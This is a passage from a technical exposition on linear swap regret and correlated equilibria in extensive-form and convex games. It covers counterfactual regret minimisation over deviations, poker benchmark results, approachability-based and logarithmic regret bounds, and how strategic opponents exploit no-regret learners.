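1. **Clean up each row.** Each entry of the output is a linear function of $x$ that is never negative. Starting at the bottom of the tree, take the smallest coefficient at each information set, subtract it from all the moves there, and add it to the sequence that leads to the set. The function does not change, because the entries at an information set add up to the entry above it. In the small tree, for example, $1-x[D7]$ becomes $x[A1]+x[D8]+x[D9]$. At the end no coefficient is negative, and at every information set at least one move has coefficient zero. These coefficients form the rows of $A$.
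2. **Find the questions.** The output is a valid strategy, so its entries at $I$ always add up to its entry for $\sigma_I$. The difference between the two is a linear function that is zero on every strategy. Clearing its coefficients from the bottom up, as before, must leave the same amount on every move at each information set $K$, since otherwise the function would be positive on some strategy. That common amount is $B[I,K]$, and the clearing procedure gives exactly the flow constraints.
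3. **Check the signs.** Suppose some $B[I,K]$ is negative, and choose the one with $K$ furthest down the tree. For every move $c$ at $K$, the right side of the constraint at $(I,Kc)$ is nonnegative, so $A[\sigma_I,Kc]$ must be positive to make up for the negative term. But the first step left a zero at some move at $K$.

Every linear deviation is therefore a random choice among deterministic rules for asking and moving, each of which turns every plan into a plan. This depends on the shape of sequence-form strategy sets and can fail for other shapes. For example, Zhang and colleagues give a linear map from a trapezoid into itself that is not a mixture of maps taking corners to corners.

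### A question worth delaying

Zhang and colleagues use a guessing game to separate timed from untimed questions. I have named its decisions to make it easier to follow. Chance sends player 1 to a red room, a blue room or a gate, with equal probability. In either room she picks 1 or 2 and earns nothing. At the gate she can stop and earn nothing, or continue. If she continues, chance picks red or blue, and she must guess which number player 2 has chosen for that colour. She earns 1 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Player 2 always earns 0.

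The mediator draws a red number and a blue number by two separate coin tosses. It recommends them to player 2, and the same numbers to player 1 in the red and blue rooms. At the gate it recommends stopping. Player 1's plan therefore contains everything she needs to guess correctly, but in a part of the tree she has not reached.

An untimed player continues through the gate without asking anything. Once she knows the colour, she asks which number her plan has in the room of that colour, and guesses it. She earns 1 whenever she reaches the gate, which gives her 1/3 on average. In the matrices, her entry for continuing before hearing any answer is 1, and so is the entry of $B$ for asking about the red room when she is at the red guess.

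A timed player has to ask her question at the gate, before she knows the colour. Asking about either room ends her questions, because neither room leads to another decision.

| Question at the gate | Payoff if red | Payoff if blue | Average from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red room | 1 | −4.5 | −1.75 |
| Blue room | −4.5 | 1 | −1.75 |
| Gate | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

Stopping is better in every case, so no timed deviation from the distribution is profitable. She cannot delay by sending an empty message either, since the mediator stops answering once her messages no longer trace a path through her tree. The result depends on the large penalty for a wrong guess. If the penalty were less than 3, she would profit from asking about one room and gambling on the other colour.

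In a second game in the paper, player 1 gains by asking early. She can stay out, or bet on whether player 2 has picked heads or tails, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she stays out, she then chooses between two moves, both with payoff 0. The mediator always recommends staying out, and its recommendation for the later choice encodes player 2's pick. A timed player can ask one question before her first move, so she learns only that she should stay out. An untimed player can also ask about the later choice before her first move, so she learns the pick, bets on it and wins 1 every time.

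The two games also differ in how much the untimed questions affect the outcome. In the guessing game, the mediator could draw player 1's numbers separately from player 2's without changing the observed play, and the untimed player would then have nothing to learn. In the betting game, each joint plan leads to its own leaf, so ruling out a distribution over joint plans also rules out the outcome it produces.

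### Whether such a mediator makes sense

A real mediator could refuse to answer questions that arrive at the wrong time. Zhang and colleagues prove a revelation principle for untimed questions, so a mediator that exchanges arbitrary messages can achieve no more than one that recommends plans. But in their proof, the mediator holds a separate conversation with each player. If it could compare conversations in a game with three or more players, it could infer the correct time from the players who obey and detect the one who asks out of turn. The equilibrium notion would then coincide with ordinary communication equilibrium, under reasonable assumptions about how often each player moves.

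This objection is weaker for learning. A learner looking back at a round already has its own strategy for the whole tree and can look up any part of it in any order.

### Running counterfactual regret minimisation on deviations

The new description is about as large as the old one. For the player with 20 cards, it has 2,040 unknowns and 820 equations, compared with 2,060 and 861 for Farina and Pipis. But each new equation divides an already known amount among the options at one state, so an algorithm can fill in the matrices by moving through the graph from its root. The auxiliary vectors $b_I$ of Farina and Pipis do not allow this, which is why their algorithm has to project onto the whole polytope in every round.

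Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) needs such a structure. It places a small regret-minimising learner at every decision and gives each one the value of its own options. *Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2022) had used CFR on merged graphs for teams whose members cannot talk to each other during play. According to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), the computation per round in such games is proportional to the total size of the graphs.

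For linear deviations, there is one learner at each state $(I,\tau)$, and it chooses between moves and questions. Let $x$ be the strategy the player used in the round and $u$ the payoff vector. A deviation would have earned

$$
\langle u,Ax\rangle=\sum_{\sigma,\tau}A[\sigma,\tau]\,u[\sigma]\,x[\tau],
$$

so each entry of $A$ has a known price. Working back from the end of the graph, the algorithm computes a value $v$ for every state:

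$$
v(I,\tau;\text{play }a)=u[Ia]\,x[\tau]+\sum_{J\text{ next after }Ia}v(J,\tau),
\qquad
v(I,\tau;\text{ask }K)=\sum_{c}v(I,Kc).
$$

The value $v(I,\tau)$ is the average value of the learner's options, weighted by the learner's current probabilities. Each learner updates its probabilities from these values, and a pass from the root then computes the next matrices $A$ and $B$.

Both passes visit each entry once, so they take time of order $|\Sigma|^2$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the player's number of sequences. The player must still find a fixed point of $A$, as in the method of Gordon and colleagues. This can be done with a linear program in time of order $|\Sigma|^{2.37}$, up to logarithmic factors. For 41 sequences that is several thousand steps, constants aside, compared with about $10^{16}$ for the bound of Farina and Pipis. The regret bound is still of order $|\Sigma|^2\sqrt T$, so in theory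 only the time per round improves.

### Four benchmark games

Zhang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on four games: Kuhn poker (four players, five cards), Leduc poker (three players, six cards, one bet per round), a two-player ridesharing game, and Sheriff (10 items, bribes up to 2, two rounds of bargaining). Their own algorithm used CFR with regret matching⁺, a variant of regret matching. Each run stopped after 100,000 rounds or six hours, whichever came first. The target in the last three columns is the older algorithm's average linear swap regret when it stopped.

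| Game | Leaves | Time per round, old / new | Speed-up | Target | Time to target, old / new | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 3,960 | 195 ms / 5.65 ms | 35× | 0.0007 | 5 h 25 min / 32.8 s | 595× |
| Ridesharing | 484 | 160 ms / 0.68 ms | 237× | 0.00009 | 4 h 7 min / 8.89 s | 1,667× |
| Leduc poker | 4,500 | 12.1 s / 42 ms | 287× | 0.224 | 6 h / 2.12 s | 10,179× |
| Sheriff | 2,376 | 50.2 s / 114 ms | 442× | 2.06 | 6 h / 2.00 s | 10,800× |

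The speed-up in reaching the target is 7 to 35 times larger than the speed-up per round, so the new algorithm also needed far fewer rounds. The theory does not predict this, since the two regret bounds have the same order. CFR often does much better in practice than its bounds, and that is probably what happened here.

The two largest figures come from the games in which the older algorithm ran out of time. Judging by its time per round, it completed about 1,800 rounds on Leduc poker and about 430 on Sheriff in six hours. The new algorithm matched those results after roughly 50 and 18 rounds. Both figures compare rough early approximations. On Sheriff, one player could still gain 2.06 by deviating. That is a large amount if the payoffs are on the same scale as in the experiments of Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm, where the best EFCE of a game with the same settings had a total payoff of 9.08.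 The figures for Kuhn poker and ridesharing are more informative about accurate solutions, because there the older algorithm completed its 100,000 rounds and reached a small regret.

The two algorithms differ in several ways, and the experiments do not separate their effects. Farina and Pipis computed their projections with the barrier method of Gurobi, a general-purpose solver, and a projection routine written for this polytope might narrow the gap in time per round. Zhang and colleagues also kept the step size that Farina and Pipis chose for a different version of Kuhn poker, so better tuning might have reduced the number of rounds.

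Zhang and colleagues also took a shortcut with the new algorithm, finding the fixed point by power iteration instead of solving a linear program. Power iteration applies the matrix to a strategy repeatedly until the strategy stops changing. It is faster in practice but does not always converge. Under a deviation that swaps two moves, a strategy that plays them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 would alternate forever between those probabilities and their reverse. The timings are therefore for a slightly different algorithm from the one in the theorem, on games with at most 4,500 leaves.

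## Linear swap regret on general convex sets and faster learning

The algorithms of Farina and Pipis and of Zhang and colleagues work only on game trees because they rely on the structure of sequence-form strategies. Other games have strategy sets of different shapes. In a routing game, for example, a strategy divides traffic among the paths through a network. In a convex game, each player picks a point from a closed, bounded and convex set $P$ in $d$ dimensions, and the player's payoff is linear in that point when the others' strategies are fixed. Extensive-form games are convex games whose strategy sets are sequence-form polytopes.

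A linear deviation on $P$ is a map $\phi(x)=Mx+a$ from $P$ to itself. As before, linear swap regret is the gain from the best such map in hindsight.

### Recognising a valid map

*Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) assumes very little about $P$. The learner only has an oracle, a routine for a task such as checking whether a point is in $P$ or finding the point of $P$ that does best against a given loss vector. If $P$ is neither too large nor too flat, a program that can do one of these tasks can also do the other.

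The method of Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, which learns over deviations and plays their fixed points, also needs a way to recognise valid maps. This is easy when $P$ is a polytope described by few inequalities. For each inequality, the learner makes one oracle call to find the strategy whose image under $\phi$ comes closest to violating it. The player with 20 cards has 41 nonnegative entries and 21 equations, so fewer than a hundred calls are enough. This gives a second proof that linear swap regret is tractable on game trees, without induction on the tree. Recognising valid maps is also easy when $P$ has few corners, because a map is valid if it sends every corner into $P$.

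For some sets, neither the corners nor the faces can be listed efficiently. The polytope of spanning trees of a network has too many of both, and a ball has no finite list of either. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that a learner who can only test whether points belong to $P$ may need a number of tests exponential in $d$ to decide whether a map is valid.

Their proof takes $P$ to be either the unit ball or the unit ball with a cap sliced off in a random direction. The map $x\mapsto -x$ is valid on the full ball but not on the sliced one, where it sends the points opposite the cap into the missing cap. Only testing a point inside the missing cap can tell the two sets apart. In $d$ dimensions, the ball has exponentially many caps that do not overlap, and each test rules out at most one of them. Because the bound is on the number of tests, it does not depend on $\mathsf{P}\neq\mathsf{NP}$.

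On such a set, a learner cannot in general calculate its own linear swap regret, because that requires finding the best valid map, but it can still keep the regret low.

### Maps that have a fixed point

The method of Gordon and colleagues uses only the fact that the map it picks in each round has a fixed point in $P$. This is easy to check by minimising the convex function $\|\phi(p)-p\|^2$ over $P$. But a learner cannot compete with every map that has a fixed point. Suppose $P$ is the interval from 0 to 1 and, in each round, a player who picks $x$ earns $x$. The map $2x$ fixes 0 and the constant map 1 fixes 1. They would increase the player's earnings in that round by $x$ and $1-x$ respectively. These gains add up to 1, so over $T$ rounds at least one of the maps gains at least $T/2$, whatever the player does.

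The average of these maps, $x+\tfrac12$, has no fixed point, so the set of maps with fixed points is not convex, and gradient descent needs a convex set to project onto.

Daskalakis and colleagues get around this with what they call a semi-separation oracle. Given any map $\phi$, it returns either a fixed point of $\phi$ in $P$ or an inequality that $\phi$ violates and every valid map satisfies. To find the inequality, let $p^*$ be the point that $\phi$ moves least, and let $u=\phi(p^*)-p^*$. If $u$ is not zero, $\phi$ moves every point of $P$ some distance in the direction $u$. Let $p_u$ be the point of $P$ furthest in that direction. A valid map cannot push $p_u$ any further, so every valid $\phi'$ satisfies

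$$
\langle \phi'(p_u),u\rangle\;\le\;\langle p_u,u\rangle ,
$$

and $\phi$ does not. For $x+\tfrac12$ on the interval, $p_u=1$ and the inequality says that $\phi'(1)\le 1$. It rules out $2x$ as well.

The learner maintains a "shell", a set of maps that contains every valid map and perhaps many invalid ones. After each round it takes a gradient step, as in the algorithm of Farina and Pipis, and then looks for a nearby map in the shell that has a fixed point:

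1. It searches a small ball of maps around the result of the gradient step, using the ellipsoid method. Whenever the map at the centre of the ellipsoid has no fixed point, the oracle supplies an inequality that cuts it off.
2. If the inequalities leave almost nothing of the ball, the learner adds them to the description of the shell and tries a slightly larger ball.
3. When it finds a map with a fixed point, it stops and plays that fixed point.

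The map it finds is almost the nearest one in the shell. The usual analysis of gradient descent still applies, even though the shell changes from round to round. The analysis requires only that the projection never moves the learner's map farther from the map it is compared with, which holds because every valid map belongs to every shell.

After a change of coordinates that makes $P$ roughly round, the linear swap regret is of order $d^4\sqrt T$ when every loss entry lies between −1 and 1. The work per round is polynomial in $d$ and $T$, so later rounds can take more computation. The result also shows that the method of Gordon and colleagues does not need the ability to recognise the deviations in $\Phi$. It does need a way of finding fixed points, because Hazan and Kale showed in 2007 that any efficient Φ-regret algorithm can be turned into one.

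### Computing an LCE to high precision

The same oracle makes ellipsoid against hope work on general convex sets. Daskalakis and colleagues describe the search for an LCE as a contest between a Correlator, who chooses a distribution $\mu$ over joint strategies, and a Deviator, who chooses one map $\phi_i$ for each player. The Deviator wins the players' total gain,

$$
\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[u_i(\phi_i(x_i),x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big].
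$$

If this total is at most $\varepsilon$ under a distribution for every choice of valid maps, then the distribution is an $\varepsilon$-approximate LCE, because the Deviator can assign the identity map to all players but one.

The Correlator can cancel the gain from any choice of maps by letting each player independently play a fixed point of its own map. As on trees, the ellipsoid method searches the Deviator's choices and collects the resulting strategy profiles as candidates, and a mixture of them is an approximate LCE. The new step is that the algorithm queries the semi-separation oracle about every player's map at each ellipsoid centre. If some map has no fixed point, the oracle returns an inequality that cuts it off.

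The running time is polynomial in the players' dimensions and in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so it grows only polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy. The algorithm requires an efficient way to compute each player's payoff vector when the other players randomise independently, which exists for a game written out as a tree.

Farina and Pipis had already confirmed their own conjecture about a central computer for extensive-form games with their 2024 method for polyhedral games, which is exact. In extensive-form games, the sequence form gives a short description of the Deviator's choices, so the ellipsoid method can cover all of them. Daskalakis and colleagues answered the question that the 2024 paper had left open, whether the approach extends to arbitrary convex sets. Their extension is not exact, because finitely many candidates may fail to cover a curved set of deviations completely.

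### Steering the record of play

*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) reduces the regret to order $d\sqrt T$ with a simpler algorithm that uses neither fixed points nor a set of maps.

The starting point is that linear swap regret depends on the history only through a single average. Let $p_t$ be the learner's strategy in round $t$, let $\ell_t$ be the loss vector, and let $\kappa_t$ consist of the matrix $\ell_tp_t^{\top}$ and the vector $\ell_t$. The average of the $\kappa_t$ determines how much the learner would have gained by applying any map $\phi$ to its strategies.

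Suppose a player knew each loss vector $\ell$ in advance and always played a best response $b(\ell)$. No linear deviation could help this player, since no point of $P$ does better than $b(\ell)$ against $\ell$. The learner therefore tries to make its own average resemble one that such a player could have produced. Steering an average of vectors towards a target set is known as approachability, which David Blackwell introduced in 1956. Blackwell's algorithm projects onto the target set, which may be hard here, so Anagnostides and colleagues use a variant by Bernstein and Shimkin (2015) that needs only best responses.

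The learner keeps a running total $U$ of the differences between its own record and an imaginary record of best responses. In each round it does the following:

1. It solves the zero-sum game in which it picks $p$ to minimise, and an opponent picks $\ell$ to maximise, the inner product of $U$ with the pair $(\ell p^{\top},\ell)$. It plays the solution $p_t$ and notes the opponent's solution $\ell_t^*$.
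2. It adds $s_t=(\ell_t^*\,b(\ell_t^*)^{\top},\,\ell_t^*)$ to the imaginary record.
3. It observes the real loss $\ell_t$ and adds $\kappa_t-s_t$ to $U$.

Let $V$ be the value of the zero-sum game. Since $p_t$ is optimal, $\langle U,\kappa_t\rangle\le V$ for every loss that can occur. Since $\ell_t^*$ is also optimal, it guarantees at least $V$ against every strategy, including $b(\ell_t^*)$, so $\langle U,s_t\rangle\ge V$. Together these give

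$$
\langle U,\;\kappa_t-s_t\rangle\;\le\;0 .
$$

Each new difference thus points away from the accumulated total, or at least at a right angle to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of $U$ grows by at most $4B^2$ per round, where $B$ is the largest possible length of $\kappa_t$. After $T$ rounds the length is at most $2B\sqrt T$, and the linear swap regret is at most

$$
4\sqrt T\;\cdot\;B\;\cdot\;\max_{\phi}\|\phi\| ,
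$$

where $\|\phi\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$ and $a$.

### The John ellipsoid

Both $B$ and the largest $\|\phi\|$ depend on the shape of $P$. Suppose $P$ is the rectangle $[-1,1]\times[-100,100]$. The map that sends $(x,y)$ to $(0,100x)$ is valid and has an entry of 100. If the learner divides the second coordinate by 100, the rectangle becomes a square and the same deviation sends $(x,y)$ to $(0,x)$, with an entry of 1. Multiplying the losses in that coordinate by 100 keeps every payoff and regret the same, but the bound improves because the set is rounder.

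Every convex set with an interior contains a unique ellipsoid of largest volume, called its John ellipsoid. Anagnostides and colleagues choose coordinates in which this ellipsoid is the unit ball. If $P$ is centrally symmetric, meaning that it contains $-x$ whenever it contains $x$, the entries of $M$, taken as one vector, have length at most $\sqrt{2d}$, and $B$ is at most $\sqrt{d+1}$, so the product is of order $d$. If $P$ is not symmetric, they apply the step to the smallest convex set containing both $P$ and $-P$. Any valid map on $P$, divided by 3, is valid on the larger set, so the bound changes only by a constant.

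Up to constants, reaching average regret $\varepsilon$ now takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds instead of $d^8/\varepsilon^2$. (The paper reports a reduction by a factor of $d^5$, but its theorem implies $d^6$.) Part of the reduction comes from a difference in scale, because Anagnostides and colleagues require payoffs between −1 and 1, while Daskalakis and colleagues bound only the individual entries of the loss vector, which allows much larger payoffs.

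The new method needs the John ellipsoid, which no efficient method can compute when the learner has only an oracle. For a polytope with an explicit list of inequalities, such as the sequence-form polytope, computing it takes polynomial time. The learner computes it only once, and Anagnostides and colleagues leave this computation out of the running time. It is open whether an efficient algorithm can reach $d\sqrt T$ without the ellipsoid.

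### Why no learner can beat $d\sqrt T$ on every set

The dependence on $d$ cannot be improved in general. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a centrally symmetric set and an adversary against which any learner has expected linear swap regret of at least a constant times $d\sqrt T$, provided that $T$ is at least of order $d^4$.

In this construction, the learner picks two vectors in each round. The first, $x$, comes from the set of vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1, and the second, $p$, has entries between −1 and 1. The adversary divides the game into $d$ equal periods. In each period it heavily rewards one new corner of the first set and penalises the corners it favoured earlier. A learner who does not follow these changes has regret of at least $d\sqrt T$ in its choice of $x$, while one who does must visit a constant fraction of the corners often.

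This variety of corners lets the best linear deviation gain more in hindsight. A linear deviation may replace $p$ by $Mx$, where $M$ is any $d\times d$ matrix with entries between −1 and 1, so it can choose a different $p$ for each corner that $x$ visited. To estimate the gain roughly, suppose that in each round the adversary picks one entry of $p$ at random and rewards or punishes it by a coin toss. The learner earns nothing on average. Each pair of a corner and an entry comes up in about $T/d^2$ rounds, and the rewards in those rounds add up to about $\sqrt T/d$ in absolute value. The best matrix has the right sign for each of the $d^2$ pairs, so it gains about $d\sqrt T$ in total.

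A player with $d$ ordinary actions can improve on $d\sqrt T$ by using the method of Blum and Mansour, which has regret of order $\sqrt{Td\log d}$. For $d=100$, ignoring constants, that is about a fifth as large.

The proof of the lower bound assumes at least $16d^2(d+1)^2$ rounds, about 2.8 million for $d=20$, so a different algorithm might do better in shorter games. The lower bound also doesn't rule out better bounds on particular sets.

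### Self-play and the logarithmic bound

The adversary above tosses coins, which makes its next move impossible to predict. Self-play is more predictable, and optimistic learners had already used this to reduce trigger regret from $\sqrt T$ to $\log T$. Farina and Pipis and Zhang and colleagues both asked whether the same was possible for all linear deviations. Pollatos and Marchesi proved in November 2026 that it is. In self-play on an extensive-form game with perfect recall, each player's linear swap regret is of order

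$$
n^2M^4\log T ,
$$

where $n$ is the number of players and $M$ is the largest number of terminal sequences that any player has. The player with 20 cards has 40 terminal sequences, one for each move. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

Each player chooses a matrix $A$ that describes a linear deviation and plays its fixed point. The matrix minimises

$$
\gamma\sum_{a,b}-\log A_{ab}\;+\;\text{the cost of } A \text{ in all past rounds}\;+\;\text{its cost in the last round again}.
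$$

The algorithm is optimistic because it counts the last round twice, using it as a forecast of the next one. The first term is the log barrier, which keeps every entry positive because $-\log A_{ab}$ grows without limit as $A_{ab}$ approaches zero. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how slowly the matrix changes.

The log barrier also measures change by ratio, so moving an entry from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as moving it from 0.1 to 0.2. This matters because a tiny change in a matrix can move its fixed point a long way. For example, if a player has two actions and a deviation switches from 1 to 2 with probability 0.001 and from 2 to 1 with probability 0.003, its fixed point puts probability 3/4 on action 1. Swapping the two probabilities changes no entry of the matrix by more than 0.002, but the new fixed point puts only probability 1/4 on action 1. Under the log barrier this is a large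 change, because one probability has tripled and the other has fallen by two thirds.

### Why the fixed point must move slowly

The regret bound for optimistic learning has three parts:

$$
\text{regret}\;\le\;\gamma\,m^2\log(T+1)\;+\;\frac{\text{squared forecast errors}}{\gamma}\;-\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\,(\text{movement of the matrices}),
$$

up to small constants, for a player with $m$ terminal sequences. The logarithm comes from the barrier. The best deviation in hindsight may have entries equal to zero, where the barrier is infinite, so the proof compares the learner with a slightly blurred version of it. Blurring by $1/(T+1)$ costs at most $\log(T+1)$ for each of the $m^2$ entries.

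As with trigger regret, the proof adds up all players' bounds and needs the negative terms to cancel the forecast errors. The negative terms measure changes in the matrices, while the errors come from changes in the players' strategies, which are fixed points of the matrices. If small changes in the matrices guarantee small changes in their fixed points, a large enough $\gamma$ makes the negative terms cancel the errors, and only the logarithm remains. This logarithmic guarantee holds only when every player follows the algorithm, because against an adversary the forecast errors may be unrelated to the learner's own movement, and the negative terms need not cancel them.

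The main difficulty was proving that the fixed points move slowly. Each entry of a fixed point is a ratio of two polynomials, and the proof for trigger deviations relied on both having only positive terms. Pollatos and Marchesi show that a weaker property is enough. If two valid matrices are mixed with positive weights, the denominator never falls when either weight rises, so it cannot suddenly come close to zero. Their proof works up the tree and relies on its structure, and they give a pair of 2×2 matrices for which the key inequality fails without that structure.

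It follows that if every entry of $A$ changes by at most a small fraction $\delta$, the fixed point moves by at most about $\tfrac52(m-1)^2\delta$. This distance is the largest difference in loss between the old and new fixed points, over all linear losses with values between 0 and 1.

The worst-case constants are large. For two players with 20 cards each, the leading term is $320\,n^2M^4\log(T+1)$, or about 3.3 billion times the logarithm. The bound then guarantees average regret of 0.1 after about $9\times10^{11}$ rounds, while the $\sqrt T$ bound of Farina and Pipis, ignoring its constants, guarantees it after 280 million. The new bound is better at high accuracy. It guarantees average regret of $10^{-6}$ after about $1.3\times10^{17}$ rounds, compared with about $2.8\times10^{18}$ for the old one.

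### Other polytopes

On a general polytope the exact fixed point can be unstable. Pollatos and Marchesi stabilise it with a small reset. Instead of solving $x=Ax$, the player solves

$$
x=(1-\lambda)Ax+\lambda q ,
$$

where $q$ is a fixed strategy in the interior of the polytope. The reset costs regret of order $\lambda T$, because the player is always drawn slightly towards $q$. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this cost but makes the fixed point less stable, and the bound for that instability grows as $1/\sqrt\lambda$. The two balance when $\lambda$ is about $T^{-2/3}$, and both are then of order $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithms and factors for the size of the game. With a million rounds, $\lambda$ is 0.0001 and each cost is about 100 before those factors, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

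A more direct calculation gives an instability term of order $1/\lambda$, and balancing that against $\lambda T$ would give $\sqrt T$ regret again. The improvement comes from treating the fixed point as the average endpoint of a random walk that starts at $q$, stops with probability $\lambda$ before each step, and otherwise applies a random map whose average is $A$. The walk takes about $1/\lambda$ steps on average, and the relative entropy between the walks for two different matrices grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Whether efficient learners can bring the regret down to a power of $\log T$ on every polytope is still open.

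The bounds on linear swap regret compare as follows, where $|\Sigma|$ is the player's number of sequences. The bounds use different payoff scales, so their powers of $T$ are easier to compare than their other factors.

| Strategy sets | Opponents | Order of regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game trees | Any | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert^2\sqrt T$ | Farina and Pipis |
| Convex sets | Any | $d^4\sqrt T$ | Daskalakis and colleagues |
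| Convex sets, after the John step | Any | $d\sqrt T$ | Anagnostides and colleagues |
| Polytopes with explicit inequalities | Same algorithm | $T^{1/3}$, times logarithms and a polynomial in the game's size | Pollatos and Marchesi |
| Game trees | Same algorithm | $n^2M^4\log T$ | Pollatos and Marchesi |

### A short test on poker games

Pollatos and Marchesi compared their algorithm, ORBITS, with the counterfactual-regret method of Zhang and colleagues on three poker games. The table shows the largest average linear swap regret of any player at the end of each run.

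| Game | Rounds | ORBITS | Counterfactual regret | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 4 players | 1,000 | 0.00053 | 0.00064 | 17% |
| Kuhn poker, 5 players | 100 | 0.0034 | 0.0046 | 25% |
| Leduc poker, 3 players | 20 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 8% |

The comparison is by number of rounds, not computing time. In Leduc poker, ORBITS must solve an optimisation problem with 260,376 variables for each player in every round, while the older method passes once through a graph of similar size and then finds a fixed point. Twenty rounds are also too few to show whether regret grows logarithmically.

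The experiments used step sizes far from those in the theorem. On four-player Kuhn poker, the theorem requires a $\gamma$ of more than two million, and the experiment used 0.00003. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can work with much faster updates than the proof allows, but the logarithmic guarantee does not cover those runs.

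## A learner facing a strategic opponent

The regret bounds above hold whatever the other players do, but they do not directly limit what those players earn. An opponent who knows the learner's algorithm can plan many rounds ahead and may give up payoff early to steer the learner into mistakes later.

The usual benchmark for such an opponent is the Stackelberg value, the most it can earn in a single round by committing to a mixed strategy before the learner replies. The learner plays a best response and breaks ties in the opponent's favour:

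$$
\mathrm{Val}=\max_{y}\;\max_{x\in \mathrm{BR}(y)}\;u_O(x,y),
$$

where $y$ is the opponent's strategy, $\mathrm{BR}(y)$ is the set of the learner's best responses, and $u_O$ is the opponent's payoff. Against any learner with low external regret, the opponent can earn about this much per round by repeating one fixed strategy, provided that some opponent strategy makes each plan the learner's only best response. It manipulates the learner if varying its play over time earns it substantially more.

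### Selling to a buyer who learns

In an example from *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022), a seller sets a price of 0 or 1 each round, and a buyer decides whether to buy before seeing the price. The item is worth 1/4 or 1/2 to the buyer with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. A seller who commits to an average price of 1/4 sells to both types of buyer, and one who commits to 1/2 sells only to the high type. Either way the seller earns 1/4 per round on average, which is the Stackelberg value.

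Suppose the buyer runs a separate learner for each type, which buys as long as buying has paid off in total so far. The seller charges 0 for the first half of the rounds and 1 for the second half:

| Rounds | Price | High type | Low type | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $T/2$ | 0 | Buys | Buys | 0 |
| Next $T/6$ | 1 | Buys | Buys | $T/6$ |
| Last $T/3$ | 1 | Buys | Does not buy | $T/6$ |

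The low type gains $T/8$ in the first half and loses 3/4 per round after that, so its total reaches zero after another $T/6$ rounds. The high type's total reaches zero only at the end. The seller earns $T/3$ instead of $T/4$. (The paper gives $3T/8$, because it has the low type buying until round $3T/4$.)

Both types finish with a total of zero and could have done no better with a fixed action, so the buyer has no external regret. Because each type has only two actions, the buyer also has no swap regret within either type, and hence no trigger regret. Learning an EFCE therefore does not protect the buyer.

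The high type would have done better by copying the low type. It would have stopped buying $T/3$ rounds earlier and saved 1/2 in each of those rounds, or $T/12$ after weighting by the type's probability. That equals the seller's extra profit. Copying is a linear deviation, as it was for the student in the signalling game.

A buyer with no linear swap regret holds this seller to the Stackelberg value. Let $b_H$ and $b_L$ be the fractions of rounds in which each type buys, and $m_H$ and $m_L$ their average payments per round. The low type would not gain by never buying, so $m_L\le b_L/4$. The high type would not gain by copying, so $m_H\le b_H/2-b_L/2+m_L$. Adding these up gives

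$$
\tfrac12(m_H+m_L)\;\le\;\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{b_H}{2}-\tfrac{b_L}{2}+2m_L\Big)\;\le\;\tfrac{b_H}{4}\;\le\;\tfrac14 .
$$

Other games allow much larger gains. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study mean-based learners, which almost always play an action that has done about as well as any other so far. Multiplicative weights and other common algorithms are mean-based. The paper gives a game with Stackelberg value 0 in which an opponent earns almost 1 per round against every such learner. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, show that a rival cannot exploit a mean-based bidder whose value for the item is public, but sometimes can if the value is private.

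### Turning regret into an opponent's payoff

Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that in games given by a payoff table, a learner with low swap regret keeps the opponent from earning more than the Stackelberg value. Mansour and colleagues proved that low swap regret is also necessary in these games, and that low linear swap regret is necessary whenever the learner's strategies form a polytope, as they do in Bayesian games and game trees.

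The proof builds an opponent who profits from the learner's regret. Suppose an algorithm has linear swap regret $R$ against some payoff vectors $r^1,\dots,r^T$, and let $M$ be the best linear deviation in hindsight. In the new game, the opponent chooses the learner's payoff vector $r$ and itself earns

$$
\frac{\langle r,Mx\rangle-\langle r,x\rangle}{\lambda+1},
$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the payoffs bounded. If $x$ is a best response to $r$, then $Mx$ cannot do better, so the Stackelberg value is at most 0. But an opponent who plays $r^1,\dots,r^T$ in order reproduces the bad run and earns $R/(\lambda+1)$ in total. The opponent's payoffs are tailored to the learner's mistakes, so the theorem guarantees that some opponent can exploit the learner, not that every opponent can.

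### Polytope swap regret

Low linear swap regret is not sufficient. The condition that Mansour and colleagues proved sufficient is low polytope swap regret, which allows every swap of whole plans. A strategy vector does not determine a distribution over plans, as the coin-tossing players in the first section showed, so the definition gives the learner the benefit of the doubt. After play ends, the learner splits each $x^t$ into a mixture $\rho^t$ of plans, and the comparison then uses the best swap function $\pi$ against that choice:

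$$
\min_{\rho^1,\dots,\rho^T}\;\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\langle r^t,\;\overline{\pi(\rho^t)}-x^t\big\rangle .
$$

Here $\overline{\pi(\rho^t)}$ is the average strategy after the swap.

This protects the learner because the opponent earns at most roughly its Stackelberg value against each plan $v$. Suppose we average the opponent's strategies over the rounds, weighting each round by the probability that the learner plays $v$. If no replacement for $v$ gains much, $v$ is nearly a best response to that average. Against $v$, the opponent therefore earns roughly what it would earn by committing to the average, which is at most the Stackelberg value.

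Even a small amount of swap regret can matter for a long time, because a response that is only slightly worse for the learner may be much better for the opponent. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the opponent's payoff can approach the Stackelberg value very slowly as swap regret vanishes.

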